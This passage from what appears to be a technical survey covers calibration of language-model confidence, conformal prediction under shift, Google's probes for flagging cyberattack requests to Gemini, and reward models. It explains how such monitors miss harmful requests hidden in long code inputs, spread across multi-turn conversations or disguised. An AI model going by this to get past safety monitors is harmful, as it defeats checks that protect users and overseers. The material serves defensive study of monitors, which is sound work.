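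OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that post-training can damage calibration. On part of the MMLU exam, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. This is probably because pretraining rewards a model for giving each possible next token the right probability, while post-training rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a model tuned on human feedback, but a single correction to its probabilities removed most of the error. Post-training may therefore exaggerate a model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

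Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that when chat models stated their confidence in words, it was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. The difference seems to be smaller in later models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found similar calibration errors for the two measures in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with stated confidence slightly ahead. They also point out that token probabilities are a problem when a model reasons before answering, because once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was.

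### Newer models on easy and hard tasks

The main experiment by Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, but the gap varied widely between tasks. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

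Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as tasks get harder or easier. If the same model's accuracy drops by 40 points between two tasks and its confidence drops by only 20, its overconfidence grows by 20 points. A deployer who measures overconfidence on one task and subtracts that amount from the model's confidence on every task will overcorrect on easier tasks and undercorrect on harder ones.

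To vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. They took the true probabilities from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their stated confidence was 80.5%, compared with a true probability of 92.0%.

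Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, though their guesses were hardly more accurate. However, the task is unusual because the model can work out the probability from facts about mortality. Deployers usually need to know whether a model's memory or logic has failed, which the model doesn't have to judge here.

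ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it.

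The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. A model that assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that assigns 90% and is right 80% of the time gets a better (lower) score of 0.17, despite being overconfident. Some of the differences between the 15 models therefore reflect how many questions they got right. The paper's finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is weak because it rests on two models whose Brier scores are equal to three decimal places.

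In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence before and after answering each question.

| Model and task | ECE before answering | ECE after answering | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
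| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives its confidence after answering, its calibration error is six times as large on logic puzzles as on trivia, although its AUROC is 0.70 on both. Its confidence scores therefore separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well on both tasks, but a cut-off chosen on trivia would be badly wrong on the puzzles. Confidence was usually more informative after answering than before, except for Claude on logic puzzles, where calibration error and AUROC both got worse, perhaps because a finished solution can look convincing even when it is wrong.

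The calibration errors may be overestimates. Kale did not restrict the format of the answers and graded them by automatic matching. If the matching rejected some correct answers, both models would look more overconfident than they were.

Kale also separated the effects of language and knowledge. Calibration stayed much the same when software translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, but it deteriorated considerably on 201 questions about local events that native speakers had written from Marathi news reports. Calibration seems to depend more on how much the model knows about a subject than on the language of the question.

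Training may improve calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trains reasoning models to state their confidence before and after thinking. The target for the first estimate is the model's chance of solving the question, and the target for the second is whether its answer is correct. This improved calibration on mathematics and question answering without much loss of accuracy. A harder test would be whether the gain carries over to kinds of problems absent from the training.

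### Rankings that depend on what counts as an error

A deployer choosing among confidence scores would like to know which works best. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 of them and found that the answer depends mostly on the type of error. They used three older chat models, Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, on four tasks:

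- Short answers to questions drawn from Wikipedia, where a wrong answer counts as an error.
- Long answers, which a language model divides into claims and checks against Wikipedia. An answer counts as an error if too few of its claims have support.
- Summaries and answers based on a supplied document. Any statement that the document doesn't support counts as an error, even if it is true.
- Questions about things that do not exist, where the model should say so.

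The table gives the AUROC of selected scores for detecting these errors, averaged over the three models. Claim-conditioned probability takes the most likely alternatives to each token and compares the probability of the ones that keep the meaning with the probability of the ones that contradict it. Semantic density measures how close the sampled answers are in meaning to the main answer.

| Score | Short answers | Long answers | Faithfulness to a document | Refusal |
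|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Response length | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

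Semantic density has the highest AUROC in the table for short answers but is below chance for faithfulness and refusal. When the researchers used the same model and compared how all the scores ranked on different tasks, Kendall's rank correlation averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. This means a pair of scores keeps the same order on a new task about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings were more stable across models on the same task, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.71.

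Methods based on agreement fail on faithfulness because they rely on samples disagreeing, which they tend to do when a model lacks a fact. When summarizing a document, a model can also add a fact it has learned but the document doesn't mention. This is an error, but the model may make it in every sample, so the samples agree.

Response length detects unfaithful responses as well as any other score in the table. Llama-2-13B made unsupported statements in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. As on IFEval, response probability can detect errors partly because it varies with length. Among responses of similar length, probability still detected errors for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but was close to or below chance for both Llama models.

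The worst-performing scores were more consistent across tasks and models than the best-performing ones. Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst for 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. As with the classifiers described earlier, text that resembles the reference sample can easily be wrong.

These results may not describe current models well. The three models got 86% to 93% of the graded short answers wrong and accepted the false premise in 83% to 96% of the refusal questions. A better model makes fewer mistakes and probably different ones. P(True) may also need a more capable model, since it did well in the larger models that Kadavath and colleagues tested. The advice that deployers should test a score on their own type of error is more likely to hold for newer models than the ranking of the scores.

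### Do learned predictors transfer better?

A learned error predictor may not beat simple confidence even on the task it was trained for, so it makes sense to check this before testing whether it transfers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict errors on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probe did worse than the average probability of the response's tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only instruction-tuned model in the group, the AUROC was 0.67 for the probe and 0.75 for the average token probability.

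The comparison somewhat favours the confidence score, because it used the whole response and the probes read only the start. But a probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, which is useful for sending hard questions to another model without generating an answer first.

In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on hidden states from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using questions from six datasets covering factual recall, reading comprehension and common sense. They then added four or five "data-agnostic" features to the hidden states. These features, such as average token entropy, are computed from the output probabilities and have the same meaning on every dataset.

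In tests on new datasets, the added features raised accuracy in 33 of 36 comparisons and AUROC in 32. For a predictor trained on reading comprehension (SQuAD) with Llama and tested on trivia, they raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, close to the 0.80 of a predictor trained on trivia without them. The gains were much smaller in tests involving common sense. With the added features, the AUROC of a predictor trained on reading comprehension and tested on SWAG, which asks how a described scene continues, fell from 0.53 to 0.51.

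Calibration, by contrast, got worse, with ECE rising in 30 of the 36 comparisons. Ha and Vo discounted this because every value was below 0.2, but in the SQuAD example ECE nearly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.15. Some of the rise may be harmless, since a predictor that has learned nothing useful can still have an ECE close to zero. But anyone who adopted the combined predictor for its better ranking would have to set the threshold again.

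The experiment does not show how much the hidden states contribute. Output probabilities alone might rank answers on a new dataset just as well, in which case the improvement would come from making the predictor rely less on hidden states. Training a predictor on only the four or five added features would show whether this is the case.

### A probe that kept its advantage, on a narrow task

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, report a more encouraging result for probes. Each prompt contains eight random noun-action pairs, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then a question about which action goes with one of the nouns. A linear probe predicts the right action from the model's hidden state, and the detector compares this prediction with the model's answer. The detector's score is the probe's confidence if the two agree and the negative of that confidence if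 they disagree, so disagreement with a confident probe is the strongest sign of an error.

The researchers fitted the probe once and then changed the prompts without refitting it. They compared its AUROC with that of the model's own confidence, measured as the difference in score between its two highest-scoring actions. The averages below come from their results for six models.

| Change to the prompts | Average advantage over confidence | Models with an advantage |
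|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New nouns and actions | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New distracting prose | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| Different amount of distraction | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New words and new prose | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| Different amount of distraction and new prose | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

In the exception, OLMoE-1B-7B, the detector did worse than confidence by 0.081 and 0.149 when two changes came together.

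The detector could keep its advantage on new prompts and still get worse, if the AUROC of both methods fell by the same amount. Across 16 models on unchanged prompts, the detector beat the model's confidence by 0.079, but it beat the entropy of the output distribution by only 0.025, which could be due to chance. The transfer results include no comparison with entropy. It is also unclear how the probe handled new actions, since it is a classifier with a fixed list of them.

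The task is very narrow. Every answer is a single token that appears in the prompt, and four of the six models had no instruction tuning. The changes replace words and filler, but the problem is still to look up a pairing. When Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the problem itself, so that a later line could replace an earlier pairing, probes recovered the right action from failed attempts only slightly more often than a simple baseline. The result is evidence that a frozen probe can still work when the content changes, but it provides little evidence about a change from looking things up to arithmetic or writing.

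### One temperature for many tasks

If confidence ranks answers well but is too high or too low, a developer can rescale it. Temperature scaling, the best-known method, was among those that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017. A model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by a number $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

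A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two options, a confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Setting $T = 2$ takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. The developer chooses the $T$ that makes the correct answers in a labelled calibration set most probable. The most probable option for each question stays the same, so the model's accuracy does not change.

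A single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a temperature above 1 would have reduced the error on the logic problems but increased it on the science questions. A temperature fitted to a mixture of the two would be a compromise that depended on their proportions.

Fitting a temperature for each task requires labelled answers from that task. In *Thermometer*, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small network on labelled examples from many tasks to predict a suitable temperature from a language model's hidden features. For a new task, the network estimates a temperature for each question in an unlabelled set, and the average is used for the whole task.

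This method works as long as the features that signal overconfidence on the training tasks also signal it on the new one. That assumption is reasonable for a new subject in a familiar multiple-choice exam, which was one of the settings tested, but less certain for a new kind of problem. A deployer must also decide which requests belong to the same task, because users don't label them.

### What split conformal prediction guarantees

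Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It makes no assumption about the model's quality, since a poor model produces larger sets.

In the version called split conformal prediction, a developer takes $n$ labelled questions that played no part in training. A score $s(x,y)$ measures how badly answer $y$ fits question $x$. For multiple choice it could be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to option $y$. The developer computes $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ for the correct answer to each calibration question. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

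$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the correct answer to the new question, which nobody knows yet. The set contains that answer exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$. Now assume that the $n+1$ questions are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Then $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores, leaving ties aside. It is at most $\hat q$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$, so

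$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 90 and the probability is 90/100.

The claim about ranks depends on exchangeability. If the new question comes from a harder task, the score of its correct answer is more likely to rank near the top, so the 90% probability is no longer guaranteed.

The method needs adapting for open-ended responses, which have no short list of options. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, divide a response into claims and remove the least certain ones. They use calibration data to decide how many to remove, so that all the remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability. Their guarantee depends on exchangeability in the same way.

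### When only the mix of tasks changes

The guarantee can fail even if the model performs exactly as before on every task. Suppose that a deployer's calibration set has six questions from task A for every one from task B. At the chosen cut-off, the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time on A and 60% of the time on B. Coverage over the mixture is

$$\frac{6 \times 95\% + 1 \times 60\%}{7} = 90\%,$$

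as promised. If users then send equal numbers of both kinds of question, coverage drops to (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5%. The error rate has more than doubled, from 10% to 22.5%. If all the traffic comes from task B, it is 40%.

Even before the change, the guarantee was of little value to someone who only asked questions of type B. Split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average over the whole mixture of tasks, so good coverage on an easy task can offset poor coverage on a hard one. Calibrating each task separately would give 90% coverage on both, whatever the mix. This requires labelled examples from every task and a way to tell which task a request belongs to, and it gives no guarantee for a task C that appears later.

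### Repairing the guarantee with weights

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the average guarantee when the inputs change in a known way. Each calibration question receives a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the new traffic}}{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the calibration data}}.$$

In the example, task A makes up 6/7 of the calibration set and half of the new traffic, so its weight is (1/2)/(6/7) = 7/12. The weight for task B is (1/2)/(1/7) = 7/2, which means that each question from B counts six times as much as one from A. The cut-off for a new question $x$ becomes the smallest $q$ for which

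$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i \le q} w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method. In the example, the weights raise the cut-off until average coverage on the new traffic is back to 90%. Coverage on type B questions could still be below the advertised 90%, for example 82% if coverage on type A is 98%.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which a standard formula estimates as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 600 calibration questions from A and 100 from B, this gives about 343, so the weighted set of 700 is roughly as informative as 343 questions drawn from the new traffic.

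The guarantee requires the correct weights and assumes that the relation between questions and correct answers has not changed. This assumption is often reasonable for language models, because the answer to a fully specified question doesn't depend on how often people ask it. It is more doubtful when the weights depend on a summary of the question, such as its topic, because questions on one topic can become harder.

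Finding the weights is the harder problem. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights, which requires no labels for the new inputs. But Uppaal and colleagues' results showed that text from different sources is very easy to tell apart. A classifier that separates the two sets almost perfectly gives nearly all calibration questions a weight close to zero and new questions very large weights.

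At an error rate of 10%, if the new question's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration questions' total weight, no finite cut-off satisfies the inequality, so the set has to include every possible answer. This is the correct result when the calibration data contain nothing like the new question, but it doesn't help a user who wants an answer.

Some methods for language models use weights that are easier to obtain. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that are close to the new prompt, and reports more reliable coverage than the standard method on MMLU. These weights are not the ratio that Tibshirani and colleagues' proof requires, so their exact guarantee does not apply. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) showed that weights fixed in advance lose little coverage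 if the heavily weighted examples come from distributions similar to the new example's.

MMLU is a favourable test for a method that gives more weight to the calibration examples nearest a new request, because all its questions have four options and a model's answer has the same form in every subject. If a deployer's users move from exam questions to summarising contracts, there may be no calibration examples close to the new requests. The method would still produce a cut-off, but the deployer would have no reason to trust it until someone had labelled some of the summaries.

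## Google's misuse probes on long and multi-turn inputs

Google faced a similar shortage of relevant examples when it built detectors for harmful requests to Gemini. Its labelled examples were mostly short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several code repositories. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes add little computation because they reuse hidden states that Gemini computes anyway, whereas checking every prompt with a second model of similar size could double the computation. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in user-facing Gemini.

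### Training, validation and test data

The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that become malicious over several messages. The paper also lists benign security questions as training data but gives no separate count for them. None of the training prompts were long.

The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, then used a validation set of only short attacks and ordinary short prompts to pick the best one and choose its threshold. They minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on benign security questions. Ordinary prompts get the largest weight because real attacks are rare.

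The training, validation and test sets share no prompts, and the test set also contains different kinds of input. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, and the ordinary validation and test prompts came from another. All the ordinary test prompts involved coding, but none of the ordinary validation prompts did. Only the test set included long inputs. These differences let the researchers check whether a threshold set on some kinds of input still works on others.

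The researchers made long inputs by adding code from public repositories to a short request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit. The benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests matched ones in the training data. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the remaining test set, but nearly all its percentages for long attacks correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231.

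### How averaging dilutes a short signal

A linear probe gives each token a score, and the developer has to combine these into one score for the prompt. The simplest way is to average them. If $h_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$ of $n$, then

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j.$$

Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is zero. A 200-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 0.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 tokens bring the average to −0.9997, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt. No threshold could separate the two in practice, because the averages of harmless prompts vary by much more than that.

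An attention probe uses a weighted average, so that relevant tokens can count for more. It first passes each hidden state through a small neural network to get $y_j$, then learns one vector $q$ for the weights and another, $v$, for the scores:

$$f_{\text{att}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

The full probe sums several such terms, called heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$. The weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. For example, if each harmful token has 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens have over 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt but only about 2% in the long prompt.

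### Taking a maximum instead

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces each head's weighted average with its highest token score:

$$f_{\text{max}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\,\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

Harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but it can cause false positives, because every additional token is another chance for a high score. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a 200-token prompt would have a 0.02% chance of a false positive and a 900,000-token prompt a 59% chance.

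The design that the researchers selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. For one head,

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t}\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}.$$

At most nine neighbouring tokens can now dilute the signal, however long the prompt is. An isolated high score also has less effect, unless that token receives most of the attention weight in its window.

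### Results on long inputs

The table shows error rates for six probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs. The "running average" probe's score is the highest value reached by an average that gives most weight to recent tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Benign long prompts flagged | Benign multi-turn security chats flagged |
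|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.8% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
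| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The averaged linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, and the attention probe missed only slightly fewer long attacks. Both flagged almost no benign long prompts, so their false positive rates did not reveal the problem.

The hidden states still contained the signal. When the researchers trained an attention probe and switched to maxima only after training, it caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. This supports the view that the probes missed attacks mainly because the signal was diluted. If the signal had been absent, the results for attacks and harmless prompts would not have differed.

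Adding long inputs to the training data cut the attention probe's misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. The hidden states for such long prompts don't all fit in the memory of Google's AI chips at once, so the researchers had to move them in and out during training. The rolling-window probe missed 3.0% without any long training data. On 231 test prompts, that is seven misses compared with about three for the attention probe, too small a difference to show that long training data works better. A company might accept the higher cost for one probe, since it is a one-off expense, but the cost would be a serious obstacle to comparing thousands of designs.

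The researchers did use information about long inputs to select probe designs. They chose the rolling-window probe after comparing designs on the test data, so its results may slightly overstate its accuracy. They also generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. These probes were trained without long prompts, but the score that guided the search included errors on long inputs. The best of these designs missed 4.8% of long attacks.

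The MultiMax repair with 20 heads missed no long attacks, but it made the probe unusable by flagging 82.1% of benign long prompts. A version with ten heads flagged 7.8% of the benign prompts and missed 0.4% of the attacks. The score is a sum of maxima, and longer prompts tend to raise each maximum, which probably explains why the version with more heads flagged more benign prompts.

Part of the problem is the threshold. The researchers also tried a weighting that penalised missed attacks less, which favours higher thresholds. With it, the 20-head design flagged 23.4% of benign long prompts and still missed only 0.9% of long attacks, although this result may come from a different one of the 100 trained probes. A deployer can measure a prompt's length exactly, so it could also set a separate threshold for long prompts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) recommends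 something similar for a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with labelled reference examples, which is to keep a separate reference set for long prompts. This substantially improved detection on long prompts without worsening it on short ones.

### Multi-turn conversations and the lack of an overall winner

The probes that handled long inputs still missed many multi-turn attacks. The attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29.3%, and the rolling-window probe missed 26.3%. The long attacks in this test are short, openly harmful requests surrounded by code, so a detector that looks for a local peak is well suited to them. In a multi-turn attack, the harm may be apparent only when several messages are read together. Hidden states at later tokens can carry information from earlier messages, but the training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks.

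The running-average probe missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of benign conversations about security. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 19.7% of those conversations. The percentages for benign conversations are imprecise because they seem to come from only 61 examples.

No method was best on every shift. The attention probe had the lowest false positive rate on benign long prompts, an AlphaEvolve design had the lowest on ordinary short ones, and a version of the rolling-window probe that took single-token maxima at test time missed the fewest short attacks. Every detector, including the language models, missed some attacks disguised to avoid detection.

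The overall ranking depends on the weight given to each kind of error. The paper's summary error rates match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 given in its formula. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash would remain first, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop from second to fourth. The paper also claims that one version of the rolling-window probe outperformed every language model, but its results table gives that probe an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The probes still came close to these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

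### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and a language model for the rest. With two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the decision for a prompt with probe score $f$ is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2,\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

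Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The probe worked better with Flash than with the more expensive Pro at every level of spending.

The exact saving is unclear because the paper gives the share of prompts that the best cascade sent to Flash as 8% in some places and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. Cutting the cost to a fiftieth would require sending only about 2%, or prompts much shorter than average.

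Whether the cascade is really more accurate is also uncertain. The 95% intervals for most of the combinations overlap. For a probe, the interval measures how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best. It leaves out variation from which prompts happened to be in the test set, which matters when some categories are so small. The researchers also found the cascade's lowest error by trying thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it probably makes the lowest error look a little better than a deployer should expect.

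A cascade cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If an averaged probe gives a long attack the same low score as harmless code, the score is below $\tau_1$, so the language model never receives the prompt. The probe therefore has to work reasonably well on long inputs for the second stage to help.

The second stage can suffer from dilution too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models tested, missed 55.4% of long attacks. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) studied this effect in 13 language models trained as safety classifiers. When the researchers surrounded unsafe passages with harmless Wikipedia text, increasing the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe inputs that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution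 therefore seems to account for most of the loss, and length itself for a smaller part. Running the classifier separately on chunks of the input recovered some of the lost accuracy, much as a rolling window does for a probe, but it requires multiple runs per input.

### When the whole conversation matters

Averaging can work better than taking a maximum when the evidence is spread across the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They used training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and tasks in which a model uses software tools.

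The attention, softmax (another weighted average) and mean probes performed best, while probes that used a maximum or rolling-window maximum were competitive only on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A single alarming word can mislead even an attention probe, which classified a user's message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when "emergency" was removed.

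The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the new datasets, which is good evidence that the ranking they learned from synthetic data transferred. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so part of this success may reflect consistent labelling, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if false positives directly affected users.

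They also tested a cascade, which sent the conversations closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged the model's score with the probe's. Half the examples in each test set were high-stakes, so borderline cases were likely to be near the median. In real traffic, where high-stakes conversations may be rare, the median conversation would usually be clearly harmless, and the cascade would send the wrong cases to the language model. Using two thresholds on the probe's score, as in the Gemini study, avoids this problem.

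Other research supports choosing how to combine scores based on the property being detected. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a paper on hallucinations, reports that the maximum's lead over the mean on one model grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the answer length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This resembles the Gemini result, since a false claim can occupy a few words of a long answer.

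In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as taking the maximum score cause false alarms when experts use sensitive terms for legitimate reasons in conversations about chemical and biological weapons. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. Their method was more accurate than existing probes in those domains, but up to 1.4 points behind the best alternative on McKenzie's data. The windows overlap, so one very high-scoring token could still raise all eight scores. Requiring the windows to come from separate parts of the conversation would test more directly for repeated evidence.

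McKenzie and colleagues also improved their probes significantly by continuing to train them on just 32 labelled examples of the kind of data they would be tested on. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 new examples, so a deployer could start with synthetic data and add labelled examples from its own users later.

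## Reward models judging unfamiliar instructions

Developers train other models to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, whereas Google's misuse probes only flag requests. If the reward model's scores are wrong for an unfamiliar kind of instruction, the model trained on them learns the mistake.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually start from a tuned language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which one a person or another model preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred response is

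$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function used in linear probes. A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt would not change the predicted probability that one response is preferred to another, so a reward of 7 may not mean the same quality on two different prompts. Researchers therefore usually measure accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. Many developers use a language-model judge instead of a reward model, or alongside one.

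Besides training, developers use rewards for best-of-N sampling, where they generate N responses and keep the one with the highest reward. This can make a reward model's rare errors common among the selected responses. Suppose one response in 100 has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates. At least one of 64 responses will have the flaw 47% of the time, and a flawed response will then probably be selected. A developer who grades the selected responses with the same reward model will mistake the flaw for an improvement.

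### Sixty-nine shifts from 2023

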